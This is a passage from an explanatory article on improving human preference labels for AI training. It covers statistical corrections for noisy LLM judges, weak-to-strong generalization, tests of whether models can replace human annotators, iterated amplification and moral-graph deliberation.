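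An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, instead measures how often the cheap judge is right when the expert prefers A and when the expert prefers B, then uses those two rates to estimate how often experts prefer A overall. If the judge and the experts disagreed 25% of the time, it would estimate that experts prefer A 54% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for labels with two options and large samples, the prediction-powered estimate always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

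### Where the correction fails

The calculation assumes that experts see a random sample of all the prompts, but developers may be tempted to send them only the difficult ones. Suppose difficult prompts make up a fifth of the total, and the crowd overrates A by 9 points on them and by 2 points on the rest. The average gap is then 3.4 points and the correct estimate is 58.6%, but the formula gives 53% if experts see only the difficult prompts. Developers can send experts a larger share of the difficult prompts if they record each prompt's chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it.

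A second assumption is that the cheap judge was not trained on the same expert labels the developer uses to check it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that otherwise the judge's errors will look smaller than they are, and the margin will be too narrow. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by splitting the expert labels into groups. They train a model on all but one group, check it on the group left out, and repeat for each group, so that every expert label is used for both training and checking.

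The expert labels also protect against correcting a bias that isn't there. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes an AI judge's preference for length. The method helped when people's verdicts did not share that preference. But in a set of news summaries that people had scored for quality, longer summaries scored higher, and the adjustment reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%. A developer could have seen that length was a useful clue in that dataset by comparing the judge with even a small sample of informed verdicts.

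The developer also can't stop collecting human labels once the correction is in place. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the share of comparisons that people judge shrinks towards zero, win-rate estimates no longer improve at the usual rate as data accumulates. This is because people's preferences vary in ways that a fixed AI judge can't predict.

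### From averages to training

An estimate of 53% doesn't show which prompts the crowd got wrong, so a developer can't use it to correct individual labels. But the same method can be used when fitting a reward model, because each training step also uses an average. The algorithm calculates a small change to the model's parameters from each label, then applies the average change. To correct this average, the developer calculates it from the cheap labels and adds the mean difference between the changes from expert and cheap labels (expert minus cheap) on pairs that have both.

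*ABC-Align* (2026) tested this idea on a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, using public preference data. The researchers kept the human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the training pairs and labelled the rest with a simulated teacher that reversed the human choice 5% to 20% of the time. In the main test the teacher's errors were random, and random errors do limited harm. An additional check covered the more important case of a teacher with a consistent bias towards some style. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to direct preference optimisation for image generators.

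Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained on both, they saw no improvement over human feedback alone, though they thought other ways of combining the two might work better.

### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

A correction to an average treats all pairs alike. A more ambitious approach predicts what one person would conclude about one question after thinking it through. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student choosing video lectures. A lecture may seem useful for the first 30 seconds but be full of mistakes that would take hours to find. Nobody can collect millions of careful reviews, but quick reactions take little effort to gather and sometimes match the careful verdict.

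The researchers built two tasks. In the first, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the second, they judged whether a politician's statement was true and could search the web. On the first task, people gave a probability after 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. On the second task, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Volunteers made about 18,600 judgements on the first task and 8,000 on the second.

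The researchers then gave the algorithms slow judgements for only about 3% of the cases in the training data and tried to predict slow judgements that the algorithms had not seen. The table shows the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probability.

| | Estimation | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, 3% of slow judgements | 0.112 | 0.127 |
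| Best algorithm, all slow judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |

With only 3% of the slow judgements, the algorithms still achieved about two thirds of the improvement. But Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset was a poor test of the idea, because the slow judgements were only a little more accurate than the fast ones. The same person gave all three judgements in a row, which may have kept the later answers close to the first. People could also stop early, so some "slow" judgements took less than 30 seconds.

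Most people also answered only a handful of questions, so the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish differences in skill from luck. And with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms learned little from the questions' wording. The most accurate algorithm on the estimation task didn't use the wording or any information about the person answering, and relied on other people's answers to the same question. It would therefore have no basis for predicting judgements about new questions, which a reward model has to do constantly.

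Evans and colleagues recommend tasks where a few extra minutes of work reliably improve the answer, and where a judgement contains more information than a single probability. Today's language models would make better use of the wording, but predicting careful judgements from quick ones would still require a dataset in which the same people judged the same answers both ways.

### Learning from weak or easy labels

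A model trained on imperfect labels can become more accurate than the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the fallible human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success as the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

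share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap. An extra training term that let the student keep its own answer when it was confident raised this to nearly 80%. Ordinary training recovered only about a tenth when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answer people preferred. This task had the worst results, and it matters most for RLHF.

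The student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot. If most of the labels on pairs of Python functions are right, a large model may learn from them that the task is to pick the working code, and then do so more reliably than the supervisor. Random mistakes in the labels won't prevent this. But if the supervisor regularly prefers polished code over working code, picking the polished function will fit the labels better than picking the one that works, and a student that fits the labels closely will learn the mistake. Stopping training early can help, since the student may learn the general task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

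A large model may copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues point out that large models are trained on vast amounts of human writing and so can predict human errors well. If a student model can easily predict what a hurried rater would say, training puts less pressure on it to use the accurate information it already has.

Later results are mixed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that student models gained more when their knowledge differed from their supervisors', but also that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which would make it harder for one model to correct another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues used no supervisor. Their method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict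 from one another, then trains the model on them. On tests of mathematics, truthfulness and helpfulness, this worked as well as training on the gold labels and better than training on crowd workers' labels. The method depends on the model already having the relevant concept, so it can't discover an unusual personal taste.

A developer could also collect labels only on easy pairs, where raters are reliable, and rely on the model to generalise to hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Clean labels on easy examples can therefore be a better use of a labelling budget than unreliable labels on hard examples.

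With preference labels, though, easy pairs can't show which rule a reward model has learned, because the better answer also looks better to the rater. A model that learned "choose what is correct" and one that learned "choose what a rater would think is correct" will agree on every easy pair and differ only on hard ones. At least some of the informed judgements therefore need to cover pairs that ordinary raters get wrong.

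### AI stand-ins for an informed rater

A model can follow a written description of informed judgement instead of learning from examples of it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a language model compared two answers according to a principle from a written list, such as which answer was less harmful. Its choices became the labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues later compared AI and human labels for harmlessness. Evaluators judged 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, 76% when it was trained on human labels and 64% before reinforcement learning.

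Avoiding harm may suit this approach because a short instruction can convey most of what the developer wants. But a principle such as "choose the more accurate answer" doesn't give the model the knowledge to apply it. Developers therefore need to test whether a model can stand in for people on a given task.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a test. It needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 or so items, and works as follows:

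1. Leave out one person, and compare that person's labels and the model's with the labels of everyone else.
2. Count how often the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of AI labels.
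4. Repeat this for each person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. A model can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and it is allowed a larger shortfall against experts than against crowd workers. For example, if an expert does at least as well as the model on 85% of items and the model does at least as well as the expert on 70%, the model can still win against that expert.

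They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With the best prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two models' conversations. Of the ten datasets, it is the closest to the labels that RLHF uses. Results also varied within a task. When scoring images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

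The test requires the same people to label every item, but preference data often comes from a large pool of raters who each label only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) therefore compare whole panels in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and check whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, the model passes if they can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chat answers, human agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.28. Disagreement was therefore 0.72, so agreement in the mixed panel may fall by at most 0.072.

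In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, the models passed in 35.3% of the combinations, or 47.3% with the best prompt for each. Every model passed at identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging persuasiveness. Newer and larger models did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but even it could not replace people on all of them.

### Whose judgement the model predicts

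Passing either test shows that a model answers like a particular group of people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on tasks with fixed categories, the judge that scores best on their measure always gives the majority's answer. If 73 raters in 100 choose the broken Python function, a model that also chooses it will score higher on their test than one that detects the fault and rejects it.

Agreement can still be a good guide to accuracy when people are usually right. Omar and colleagues could check this on one dataset of small photographs with known contents, which individual people labelled correctly 94% of the time. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt they tried, 9 were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people don't judge planted factual errors or difficult programs nearly as well, so this result may not carry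 over to those tasks.

A pass can also mean little when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because its labels could not make such a panel much worse. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. They also simulated raters from two groups with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. A developer who cares about both groups can test each separately if the data records each rater's group.

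The simplest way to make these tests measure informed judgement is to use informed annotators. A model that passes when the three annotators are experts with search tools and no time limit is a reasonable substitute for another such expert, whereas one that passes when they are crowd workers with three minutes is only a substitute for another hurried crowd worker, however capable the model is.

Even careful judgements can differ from the truth. Evans and colleagues tried predicting that everyone would give the correct answer with complete confidence after deliberating. The error was 0.216 for estimation and 0.242 for political statements, far worse than always predicting 50%. This was because people remained unsure or mistaken after several minutes of work. A developer who wants correct answers should train on correct answers where they exist. Predicting people's considered judgements makes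 more sense for questions about what they value, which have no answer key.

### Amplifying a person's judgement

For questions that no expert can settle, a developer has no informed judgements to sample. Christiano's *iterated amplification* is a method for trying to construct them. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gets a model to answer those. The runner with the sore knee might ask separately what pain at night can indicate, whether the trial covered marathons, and how long a stress fracture takes to heal. The person combines the answers into a verdict that is better than either the person or the model could reach alone. The developer then trains the model to give such verdicts directly, and the person uses the improved model to help with harder questions.

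The training step is called *distillation*. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, by the research organisation Ought, describes the early stages of distillation as similar to predicting slow judgements from fast ones, which is partly why Ought worked on that dataset. If a model can't predict what one person would conclude after a few minutes, it will have trouble predicting what a person would conclude with the help of many assistants.

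Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the scheme in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program split up the problems instead of a person. The models learned to solve the problems without seeing the correct answers to the hard ones. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues used a related method with real people. A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters could judge each step without reading the book. The final summaries were sensible, but most were well below the standard of an informed reader. People who had read the book rated about 5% of them as highly as a typical summary written by a person.

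Small errors can add up in such a process. If a question splits into five parts and each of those into five more, the verdict depends on 25 basic answers. If each answer is right 98% of the time, independently, and any mistake makes the verdict wrong, the verdict will be right only about 60% of the time. Checking answers in several ways can reduce the problem. How to handle questions that don't split well, such as whether an essay's argument holds together, is less clear, because the fault may lie in how the parts fit together rather than in any one part.

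### Deliberation and the moral graph

People may also disagree about what matters most in answering a question, and breaking it into factual parts won't settle that. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman address such disagreements in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked 500 Americans how a chat model should respond to three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

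A chatbot first asked each participant what they would pay attention to in order to respond well, then turned their answers into a short description of a value, such as helping the girl to examine her own reasons. Participants then read stories about someone who had moved from acting on one value to acting on another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Each judgement is an arrow from one value to another in a *moral graph*. In that situation, a model should follow the values that many people regard as wiser than the alternatives.

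This process lets a participant recognise someone else's value as an improvement on their own, which a vote between finished answers does not. It also lets relevant experience count without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. On the abortion question, values from women who had themselves sought such advice often ranked at the top.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. That is unusually broad support for contested questions like these, and some evidence that people will accept a result they did not choose. It isn't evidence that the winning values are the wisest, since people can be satisfied with a fair process that reaches a poor conclusion. The stories may also have influenced participants, because the language model that wrote them could make one change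 of values sound more like growth than another. A developer could check for this by showing other participants a story in which the same person changes values in the opposite direction and also describes it as growth. If they approve of that change just as often, the graph's arrow between the two values reflects the storytelling rather than a considered view about which is wiser.
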